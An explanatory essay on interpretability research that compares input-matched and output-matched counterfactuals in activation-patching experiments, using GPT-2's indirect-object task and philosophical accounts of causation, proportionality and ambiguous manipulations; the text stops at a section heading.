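# Output-matched and input-matched counterfactuals in causal claims about model internals

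## What does a causal claim about a part of a model compare?

Interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and many of their findings are causal claims, such as that a layer stores a fact or that a component produced an answer. Such a claim compares what the network did with what it would have done if that part had been in a different state. The comparison is input-matched if the different state is the one that a particular alternative input produces, and output-matched if it can be any state that leads to a specified output. These labels are descriptive, not standard, and researchers discuss the distinction under names such as resampling, equivalence classes, non-identifiability and ambiguous manipulation. The central question is how much a causal claim weakens when many internal states lead to the same output.

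### The parts of a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work for people outside the field. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The successive versions of the vector at each token position form the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

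Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head at one position gives a weight to each earlier position, but not to later ones, and adds a weighted mixture of the information there to the residual stream. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream has 768 numbers at every position. A site is any part of the model on which a researcher intervenes, such as a neuron, a head, a layer's output or a direction in activation space. The site's state is its activation values during one run.

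After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the tokens' probabilities. That sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Experiments with two candidate answers usually use this logit difference as their metric.

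The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the correct continuation, "Mary", is the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model but reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it requires the correct name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the wrong name.

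The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives the raw scores for a nearly identical sentence. "Mary" received a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable. The logit difference is designed to compare only the two names, so it leaves out "the", which ranked second, just ahead of "John". A component that raises both names' logits equally, for example because the sentence calls for a name at this point, has no effect on the metric.

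### One patching experiment

Activation patching means overwriting a site's state in one run with its state from another run and measuring the change in the output.

1. Run the model on the original sentence, the clean prompt, and save the state of every site of interest. The model favours "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one detail. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that Mary now gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". The new sentence has as many tokens as the old one and is just as ordinary.
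3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, overwrite its state with the one saved in step 1. Everything after that site recomputes from the copied value.
4. Take the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", and see how far it has moved from its value in step 2.

The altered run is the recipient, and the run that supplies the copied state is the donor. Researchers usually rescale the result:

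score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each word stands for the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean difference. The tutorial averages over eight prompts of this kind, which gives a clean value of +3.55 and a corrupted value of −3.55. A patch that only left the model undecided between the two names would therefore score 0.5. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that indiscriminate damage to the model can look like partial recovery in this way, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

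When the tutorial patches the residual stream one layer and position at a time, only the position of the second name matters in the early layers, and a patch there recovers nearly everything. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word, "to". Part of this pattern follows from the design, because the words before the second name are the same in both prompts and attention heads cannot read from later positions. The states at those earlier positions are therefore identical, and copying them changes nothing. The design did allow the model to pass the information through the words between the second name and "to", but the model passed it directly.

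Patching single heads narrows the search further, to a few heads that matter. One is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues classify as a name mover head. It attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it towards the output. Other heads keep it from attending to the name that occurs twice.

A high score shows where information is, but not what the model does with it. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an alternative explanation of the shift at layers 7 and 8. The same shift would appear whether heads there carry the fact that "John" is a duplicate or carry only the name "John" and later layers compute the duplication.

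Researchers also apply the method to much newer models, where the effects are often less clear. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches states between an original and an altered prompt in two open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Patching the two chosen groups of tokens together recovered 16.2% and 19.3% of the difference between the output distributions.

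### Direction of copying, and ablation

The experiment above copied clean values into a corrupted run. One can also copy corrupted values into a clean run and check whether the model still gives its original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. The first, which they call denoising, shows whether a site's clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run. The second, noising, shows whether that state is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

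In their toy case, component C responds only if A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough to recover the behaviour, and corrupting A does no harm. Real models contain approximations of both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which take over the copying when the regular ones fail, so a test of necessity can understate what the regular heads normally do.

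Ablation is a cruder intervention than patching. Both overwrite a state, but ablation, usually done in a clean run, aims to remove what the site contributes, and the replacement need not come from a matched prompt.

| Procedure | Recipient | Replacement for the site's state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising patch | corrupted run | its state in the clean run |
| Noising patch | clean run | its state in the corrupted run |
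| Zero ablation | clean run | zeros |
| Mean ablation | clean run | its average state over a set of inputs |
| Resampling ablation | clean run | its state on another input, often a random one |

Noising patches and resampling ablations are nearly the same, and Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" as another name for noising. They differ in how carefully the researcher has matched the donor to the recipient.

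Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a site's average output as a kind of constant. The researchers instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of sentences, so even "removing" a head involved choosing alternative sentences. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, some name always occurs twice, so an average over such sentences would preserve the information that there is a duplicate. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar constant.

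Three other methods rely on the same sort of comparison. One is steering, which adds a vector to a site's state while the model runs, to push the output towards a desired behaviour. The resulting state may be one that no actual input would produce.

Causal abstraction tests whether a site in the model plays the role of a variable, such as "the name that occurs twice", in a proposed algorithm. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the test succeeds when interventions on the variable "have the same effect as interventions on the model component".

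Counterfactual explanation means finding a change to the input that would have changed the output, without intervening on the model's internals. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) formalises it as an answer about both the fact that occurred and a foil that did not.

### "This head caused the answer"

The philosophical account behind these methods comes from David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which begins from the idea that a cause makes a difference, and that this must be "a difference from what would have happened without it". When two events c and e both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c. Lewis determines what would have happened by comparing possible worlds: "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without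 C. An event c causes e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, so c can be a cause even if something else would have brought e about in its absence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research takes this theory for granted, since most of its causal methods change an input or an internal state and observe the output.

Lewis had in mind events like battles and deaths, which either occur or do not. But a head outputs some vector on every run, so "had the head not done this" covers every other vector it could have output. Closeness does little to narrow the choice, because the closest alternatives barely differ from the actual vector and would normally leave the answer unchanged. There is also no clean way to remove the head's contribution. Lewis later imagined the cause removed from history without a trace, and the obvious counterpart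 in a network is zero ablation, but the choice of zero is arbitrary. Lewis's barometer example fits better. In it, a family of possible readings depends on a family of possible pressures, and a question about one reading makes sense only when that reading is compared with another.

Some philosophers have concluded that causal claims in general need a stated contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. On Jonathan Schaffer's account, a complete causal claim has four places, as in "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*".

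*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) formalizes contrastive causal claims and shows that an ordinary causal claim, with no contrast stated, is true exactly when the contrastive claim is true for some alternative cause and some alternative outcome. This condition is very easy to meet in a neural network, because replacing the output of almost any attention head with some sufficiently extreme vector will probably wreck the model's output. Almost every head would then count as a cause of the answer.

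Whether head 9.9's actual state favoured the answer "Mary" over "John" depends on which alternative state of the head we compare it with. If the alternative is the head's state when Mary gives the drink, the head would be copying "John", and the claim that its actual state favoured "Mary" has good support. If the alternative is the head's state on a sentence in which Mary and John went to the park, the head should still be copying "Mary", and the same claim should fail.

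Less obvious choices also matter. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary", as in the experiment above, changes both who the indirect object is and where that person's name appears in the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that also reversing the names in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave") separates the two, because the indirect object changes while its position stays fixed. Replacing the second "John" with a third name would instead pick out the parts of the model that respond to whether a name is repeated at all. None of these prompts would show how the model identifies the sentence as English, since they are all in English.

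In most patching experiments, the researcher picks the alternative by writing the corrupted prompt. That prompt "essentially defines the task", according to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions. In the BlackboxNLP competition, the organisers' benchmark supplied a fixed counterfactual for each input to keep evaluation consistent. With resampling, the alternative can be drawn at random.

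The word "counterfactual" does not settle which alternative to compare against either. Some authors reserve it for inputs with a different correct answer, while Mueller applies it to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input. Under the broader usage, the alternative need not come from an input. We could choose it by the output instead, accepting any state of head 9.9 after which the model answers "John", regardless of which input or edit produced that state. This leaves open how the alternative should be chosen, and whether choosing it by the output changes what the causal claim means.

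## What does it mean to match the comparison on the output instead of the input?

We can state the difference exactly by splitting the network's computation at the site under study. An input x produces the site's state, h = g(x). It also produces everything else the later computation uses, which we call the context, c = k(x). The rest of the network turns the state and the context into an output, y = f(h, c). If the site is head 9.9's output at the word "to", the context includes the outputs of the other heads and what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

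In this notation, the input-matched reference for an alternative input x′ is:

h′ = g(x′)

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, base their evaluations on references of this kind.

The output-matched reference for an output y′ is its same-output set, which contains every state that leads to y′:

S_c(y′) = {h′ : f(h′, c) = y′}

Mathematicians call this the preimage of y′, here for a fixed context.

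Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusals as their running example, which includes both ideas. One question is how much more often the model refuses if we replace a layer's state with a fixed value. Another is what state would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Any state that makes the model refuse would answer this second question, but they point out that the answer supports a claim about that one run, not about other prompts.

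An input-matched claim compares the actual state with one alternative, so running the patch shows whether it is true. An output-matched claim uses a set of alternatives and is incomplete until we specify how closely two outputs must agree, which output to require, whether to include states that no input produces, how many members of the set the claim covers, and whose output determines membership.

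### How closely must the outputs agree, and with what?

The coarsest test of whether two outputs match is whether they have the same top answer. A patch that lowers GPT-2 small's usual logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from about 3.5 to 0.1 leaves "Mary" as the top answer, while a patch that lowers it to −0.1 makes "John" the top answer, even though the patches remove similar amounts of the model's preference (97% and 103%). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share of predictions that flip and the average proportional fall in the logit difference, and argues that the second measure better reflects how well a patch worked.

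Graded measures have the opposite weakness, since they can make a small shift in probability look like a change of answer. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) took the part of one attention head's output that carries information about tasks such as picking the largest item, and injected it from donor runs into other runs of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222 but did not change the ranking of the answers, even on prompts where the candidates were nearly tied. Donors that shared the answer but required a different computation produced a similar shift.

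Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall and found that the last token of the subject's name had a larger relative effect when measured by probability (4.33) than by logit difference (1.22).

The choice of what counts as the same output also determines how large the same-output set is. Requiring a particular logit difference imposes one equation on the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at a given position, which normally leaves a 767-dimensional surface of states. Requiring only that "John" rank first imposes inequalities, which leave a full 768-dimensional region. Requiring the same probability for every token in the vocabulary imposes tens of thousands of equations and may leave little besides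 the original state. The claim that many states lead to the same output is therefore much stronger for full distributions than for top answers.

The claim also depends on the choice of y′. If y′ is the corrupted answer, "John", the reference contains states that would have changed the answer, and the claim is about why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John". If y′ is the original answer, the reference contains other states that also lead to "Mary". Patching in one of those states tests which differences between states do not change the later layers' output, so an effect would be surprising.

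Benchmarks mix these cases. For each sentence of the Mary-and-John type, Mueller and colleagues supply eight alternatives. One reverses the names in the opening clause and keeps the correct answer, two make the other name correct, four make a new name correct, and one has no correct answer.

Inputs with the same output can also differ in content. In their multiple-choice task, the prompt states that salmon meat is pink, and the model has to give the letter next to "pink". If the colour is changed to yellow in both the question and the option, the correct letter is still "D". The same set can therefore include a state that carries "pink" and one that carries "yellow".

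Finally, one can restrict the set to reachable states, meaning states that some actual input produces. Patching from real inputs does this automatically, which Mueller and colleagues cite as an advantage of the method.

### Some members, the average, or all of them

A small example shows why it matters how many members a claim covers. Let the site's state be a pair (h1, h2), where each number is 0 or 1, and let the network output 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The recipient's state is (0, 0), so its output is 0. The states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all give output 1. Suppose they occur with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among donors with output 1.

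We test h1 by copying it from a donor and leaving h2 at 0. The donors (1, 0) and (1, 1) both supply h1 = 1, which changes the recipient's state to (1, 0) and flips the output to 1. The donor (0, 1) supplies h1 = 0, which the recipient already had, so nothing changes. The test of h2 works the same way.

| Donor | Frequency | Output after patching h1 alone | Output after patching h2 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
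| (1, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect | | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

Does h1 make the difference between output 0 and output 1?

- **Some:** yes. At least one state with output 1 has an h1 that flips the recipient. The same is true of h2.
- **Average:** mostly. Patching h1 flips the output 80% of the time, and patching h2 flips it 30% of the time.
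- **All:** no. The donor (0, 1) is a counterexample for h1, and (1, 0) is one for h2.

Theorists of causation would call "the site had a state with output 1" an ambiguous cause, since different ways of bringing it about have different effects. Naming one donor removes the ambiguity, because the effect can then be read from a single row of the table.

Only the average separates h1 from h2, and it does so by weighting each donor by its frequency. If the frequencies 0.7 and 0.2 are swapped, the averages become 0.3 for h1 and 0.8 for h2, although the network is the same. An average effect therefore describes a network together with a population of donors. The averages also don't divide the effect between the two parts. No patch can change the output by more than 1, but the averages add up to 1.1 because the donor (1, 1) counts towards both.

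This network is the OR gate from Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, where restoring either component alone recovers the behaviour. That result requires both components to be on in the clean run, the donor (1, 1). A clean run with the state (1, 0) has the same output, but patching from it would identify only h1.

The ambiguity can also disappear when we reverse the direction. If the recipient is (1, 1) and the reference is "any state with output 0", the only state to compare with is (0, 0). Patching h1 or h2 alone then has no effect, whether we consider some, the average or all of the reference states. In an AND gate, output 1 has a single state and output 0 has three.

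Published methods use all of these readings. For the single prompt, Joshi and colleagues ask for some state that would have produced a refusal. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses an average to test a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. If the hypothesis treats two inputs as equivalent at some part, swapping that part's states between them should not reduce performance. Throughout the network, the method replaces states with those from inputs drawn uniformly at random from the ones the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then compares the average performance with the original.

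Causal scrubbing requires the inputs to agree on a hypothesised intermediate value, which need not be the final output. The resulting set can still be as mixed as the one in the table. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a component is hypothesised to compute whether at least one of the first two numbers in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) agree on this, but (5, 6, 7) meets the condition with both numbers and (8, 0, 4) with only the first. These inputs correspond to the donors (1, 1) and (1, 0).

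Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require all members to pass, as in the "all" reading, although their set comes from a region of inputs rather than from a shared output. They study circuits, subsets of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Components outside the circuit still need values during a test. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every state that the outside components can reach on any input in a continuous region.

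Sampling donors can refute such a claim but cannot prove it, so the researchers use software that proves bounds on a network's output and apply it to vision models. The standard is so strict that, in the toy example, the donor (0, 1) would defeat the claim about h1 even if it occurred only once in a million runs.

### Whose output puts a state in the set?

In the OR example, nothing outside the site affected the output, so copying a donor's whole state always reproduced the donor's output. This can fail when a context outside the site also affects the output.

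Let the output be y = h1 XOR c, which is 1 when exactly one of h1 and c is 1. The donor has h1 = 1 and c = 0, and the recipient has h1 = 0 and c = 1, so both have an output of 1. Copying h1 from the donor into the recipient makes the recipient's h1 and c both 1, so its output falls to 0 even though the donor and recipient had the same output before the patch.

The same-output sets for the two contexts explain this. When c = 0, only h1 = 1 gives output 1, so S_0(1) = {1}. When c = 1, only h1 = 0 does, so S_1(1) = {0}. The sets have no member in common. The definition of S_c(y′) uses the recipient's context, so h1 = 1 is not in the recipient's set for output 1. Classifying states by the donor's own output gives a different set:

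D(y′) = {g(x′) : f(g(x′), k(x′)) = y′}

By that rule, h1 = 1 does count as a state with output 1. A researcher who selects donors by their answers is using D(y′), which does not guarantee what the patched recipient will do.

Wang and colleagues studied a real case with a similar structure. What they call S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads send one signal for which name to avoid and another for where that name first appeared. Reversing the two names in the opening clause produces a donor whose correct answer is still "Mary". The donor's name signal is right for the recipient, but its position signal is inverted.

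To measure the signals separately, they patched these heads from six datasets built for the purpose. When the name signal was random, the logit difference was 2.45 with the original position signal and −1.96 with the inverted one, so inverting the position signal can be enough to reverse the model's preference. Another change that also kept the answer had almost no effect. They added words at the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, and the logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after.

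Some hypotheses predict that the patched output will match neither run. Mueller and colleagues propose that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the recipient's options are A, B, C and D, with the correct answer, "pink", in fourth place, and the donor's are E, Z, F and L, with "pink" in third place. Without patching, the recipient should answer "D" and the donor "F". If a site carries only the position, patching it should make the recipient answer "C", the third letter on its own list, whereas patching a site that carries the letter itself should produce "F".

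Patching along directions trained to carry the position gave the predicted answer in 88% of cases at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, on easy school science questions. That average covers donors that changed the position, the letters or both. A donor that outputs "F" can therefore supply a state that makes the recipient output "C", and calling that state an "F state" would misdescribe its effect.

The XOR pattern is useful in behavioural tests too. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) build groups of four questions by combining two rules with two situations. Changing only the rule or only the situation changes the right answer, but changing both restores it. A deterministic model that ignores either one cannot answer all four correctly. A small Qwen model that they fine-tuned for such decisions correctly answered 57% of ordinary questions on unfamiliar rules, but got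 all four right in only 9.6% of the groups. Two identical correct answers are weak evidence that the model reached them in the same way.

### When the patch cannot fail

Defining membership by the recipient's output, as S_c(y′) does, would avoid the surprise in the XOR example but makes the basic experiment circular. A state belongs to the set exactly when patching it in at the whole site gives y′, so the success rate is 100% by definition, whatever the site represents.

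The one open question is whether the set has any members. If it has none, the site cannot produce y′ in this context, which would be a real finding. But the set is seldom empty for large sites. For example, the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, can produce almost any token.

Selecting donors by their own outputs removes the circularity only if the recipient's context can still affect the output. If we copy the residual stream at every position after some layer, the later layers receive no other input. The recipient must then reproduce the donor's output, so the patch again succeeds for reasons unrelated to what the researcher wanted to learn about the site.

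A result is informative only if the definition does not guarantee it. One way to get such a result is to patch only part of the site. In the OR example, copying the whole pair from any of the three donors gives output 1. Only the separate patches, with average effects of 0.8 and 0.3, distinguish h1 from h2.

Another is to move the state into a different context, as Quirke did with a head that matters when Qwen2.5-7B adds and subtracts clock times. After ablating the head, restoring its own state at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Copying its state from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying it from a control prompt with the same computation as the recipient raised that log-probability by 1.338, so the increase is not evidence that the state transferred "addition". The state evidently carried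 something broad about the prompt, which restoring it within one prompt could not have revealed.

A third option is to look at features of the output that played no part in choosing the donor. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) does this with models that answer questions about text in images in several languages. Patching in a state from the English version of the same question moved answers into Latin script and sometimes recovered the correct English answer, with exact match rates of 4.1% to 25.5% across settings. When the donor was a different English question, the share of answers in Latin script stayed high, at 52.0% to 82.5%, but exact matches fell to between 0% and 0.8%. Both kinds of donor can qualify if the specified output is "an answer in Latin script". Comparing the answers themselves shows that the matching donor may have supplied the correct one, so recovering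 it does not prove that the model already held it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a definition that makes the role of context explicit. Their behavioural null space contains the changes v that leave the output of a function ψ the same for every state in a chosen collection X:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in X}

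Let ψ be the rest of the network in the recipient's context. If X contains only the recipient's actual state, the null space is the same-output set for the original answer, written as differences from that state. For each state added to X, a change must also leave that state's output the same, which rules out some changes that were harmless for the first state. Grant and colleagues use small constructed networks to show that a patched state can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. A patched state can also contain a change that has no effect in the tested context but alters the output in another.

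## Can "any state with this output" count as a single cause?

Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can reach the same total with different proportions of each, so a doctor who tells a patient to lower their total cholesterol leaves open which kind to lower. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, uses a simplified version of this case to define an ambiguous manipulation as one that sets a variable to some value without determining the underlying quantities that produce the effect. An output-matched reference is ambiguous in the same way, because many states can share an output.

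| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

In the invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The overall risk is about 0.48, and setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could cut it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8.

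We could describe the effect of a medium total by reporting both numbers, answering "can't tell", or averaging the two according to how likely each mixture is. The average risk is 0.61 among people who have a medium total naturally, but a drug need not reproduce the natural mixture. Giving one number as if it were the only one is misleading, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial would do exactly this. Randomisation determines who gets the drug, but everyone in the treated group gets the same drug, so the data can't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have had the opposite effect on risk. A patching experiment that always picks its donors by one rule has the same limitation.

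With cholesterol, one could at least argue that the natural mixture is the sensible default. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives a case with no such default. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let C record whether they differ. If both are 0, we can make them differ by changing A or by changing B, and nothing about C favours either method. But anything that depends on A alone will respond only if we change A.

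### When a set of states has one effect

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that both medium mixtures carry a 0.3 risk of heart disease. A medium total now has a definite effect on heart disease, however we reach it. But HDL also affects a second illness, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting the total to medium still has an ambiguous effect on that illness.

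In the notation for networks, a set of states S can stand in for a single cause if all its members have the same effect in every context and on every outcome that the claim covers:

f_o(h, c) = f_o(h′, c) for all h and h′ in S, and every covered context c and outcome o

Here f_o is the part of the network's behaviour that outcome o measures. The recipient's same-output set, S_c(y′), meets this condition automatically for one context and for the output that defines the set. Claiming that it meets the condition for other contexts or other outcomes requires evidence.

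The two medium mixtures agree only because Spirtes and Scheines gave them equal risks. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences do not happen. This assumption is called faithfulness, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax it to allow for determinate effects. In a network, the states in a set probably also need a structural reason to have the same effect across many contexts. For example, if the later layers depend only on the state's value along one direction, all states with the same value along that direction have the same effect.

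### Grouping states by what they do

One can start with a variable like total cholesterol and check whether it is ambiguous, or build an unambiguous variable from the detailed states. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) take the second approach in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, for images and a behaviour that the images influence.

In their main example, one hidden coin flip decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect, but the coin flip behind it also makes the behaviour more likely by a route that bypasses the image. Suppose, for illustration, that the behaviour has a base probability of 0.1, the horizontal bar adds 0.5, and the vertical bar's coin adds 0.3.

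| Image | Probability of the behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Probability when someone substitutes the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The observational partition groups images with the same probability in the middle column, which gives four classes here. The causal partition does the same with the last column, which gives two. Substituting an image does not change the coins, so drawing a vertical bar on a blank image would mislead an observer without changing the behaviour. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause of the behaviour as the variable for which causal class an image belongs to, which in this case is whether the image has a horizontal bar.

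Under the Causal Coarsening Theorem, each causal class consists of whole observational classes for almost all probability distributions with a given observational partition. A researcher can therefore test one image from each observational class and extend the result to the rest of that class. An exception occurs only if two images have exactly the same observed probability but different effects. The model's probabilities must then satisfy a polynomial equation whose solutions have zero volume in the space of possible distributions. For instance, if the horizontal bar and the first coin each added 0.4, the two images with one bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5, but their effects would be 0.7 and 0.3.

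We can't conclude that donors with the same output nearly always have the same effect. An observational class contains only states with equal output probabilities, but researchers often group donors by their top answer, which merges many classes. Exceptions, where states with equal probabilities have different effects, are also more common in a network. A state made up of hundreds of numbers will usually have occurred with only one context, so the observed probability of an answer given that state is 0 or 1, and many states tie. The XOR network above has such a tie, since h1 = 0 and h1 = 1 both occurred in runs with output 1.

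Requiring every state in a class to have exactly the same effect can also be too strict. In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) extend the theorem to continuous variables by sorting outcomes into bins, but they warn that if every state has a different effect, each class has only one member. This seems likely in a language model if the outcome is the full distribution over next tokens. They prove that looser partitions exist, in which any sizeable part of a class has nearly the same average effect as the whole, though individual states can still be exceptions.

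Even with the right classes, an experimenter has to choose a particular member of a class. Chalupka and colleagues require an intervention on the cause to leave other predictive features, such as the vertical bar, unchanged. They approximate this by searching for the most similar image in the desired class. When they had trained their classifier only on naturally occurring images, almost 40% of these edits failed to change the behaviour as intended, so knowing the causal class of every observed image still left a lot unknown about unobserved ones. After twenty rounds of testing edited images and retraining on the results, about 6% failed.

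### A bottleneck and a single head

"Any state with this output" is a legitimate single cause if everything the output depends on passes through one site. There is then no separate context, so the output y = f(h) depends only on the state h at that site, and the sets of states with the same output are exactly the classes of the causal partition for that output.

The full residual stream at every position after layer 6 of GPT-2 small is a bottleneck of this kind for the next word. The states that lead to "Mary" may still affect the words after it differently, because the model keeps attending to the earlier positions as it continues the sentence. Like the medium total, the set of these states can have a single effect on one outcome and several different effects on another.

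For a single head, however, whether a state belongs to the "John" set depends on the context, as in the XOR network. Suppose, as a simplification, that the head adds a to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the rest of the model adds b. "John" has the higher logit when a + b is below zero, so a state with a = −1 belongs to the set if b is 0.5 but not if b is 2.

In this head, the value of a is a well-defined coarse cause. Two states with the same a have the same effect on the logit difference, even if they differ in b and in hundreds of other ways. The set of states after which the model prefers "John" includes many values of a, which have different effects in other contexts. Requiring an exact logit difference would pick out a single value of a in each context. Real heads also feed into later heads, which could respond differently to states that this simple model treats as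 equivalent.

The definition that Chalupka and colleagues use is limited here because it averages over the hidden variables. In the XOR network, if the context is 0 half the time, both values of h1 produce output 1 in half of the contexts. The two values would fall into the same causal class, and h1 would appear to make no difference, although it decides the output in every context. An averaged partition is suitable for predicting results across a population of prompts, but a claim about individual runs needs the stricter condition, which checks each context separately.

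### Why prefer a coarse cause at all?

Philosophers discuss this question as one of multiple realisation, in which many different detailed states can amount to the same higher-level state. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, recounts Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that does not fit into a round hole. The exact arrangement of the peg's particles is enough to explain this, but that explanation leaves out the fact that any rigid square peg of that size would also have failed to fit.

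In the most discussed example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Was the cause that the target was red, or that it was scarlet? In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo says that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would also have pecked at crimson. "Coloured" does not screen off red, because a coloured target that isn't red could be green, and Sophie wouldn't have pecked at that. Red is therefore proportional to the pecking, meaning that it is enough for the effect and contains no unneeded detail. Yablo holds that a cause must be proportional to its effect.

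Strict proportionality is hard to accept as a condition of truth. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a function that gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. On a strict reading, "X = 3 caused Y = 6" would be false just because X = 22 would also have given 6. James Woodward agrees with them in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. It is false that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured, since this implies that she would peck at any colour, whereas saying that she pecked because it was scarlet only omits that other reds would have worked too. By the same reasoning, the existence of many other states that lead to "Mary" makes the claim that head 9.9's actual state favoured "Mary" over "John", compared with a particular donor's state, less complete but does not refute it.

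A true coarse causal claim implies more than a true fine-grained one. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* shows that Yablo's "enough for", the determinate effects of Spirtes and Scheines, and the causal classes of Chalupka and colleagues amount to the same idea. The best cause is the coarsest grouping in which every group still has a determinate effect. If being red rather than non-red makes Sophie peck, then so does being scarlet rather than cyan, or crimson rather than lime, but the reverse does not follow. The inference fails if either side of the contrast is ambiguous, as "non-scarlet" is because it covers both crimson and cyan.

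Whether every state in an output-matched set has the same effect matters for the choice of reference. If they all do, a true claim about the whole set entails the corresponding claim about each donor in it, while a comparison with one donor entails nothing about the others. If the effects differ, a claim about the whole set no longer entails the corresponding claim about each donor.

### Too coarse to explain how

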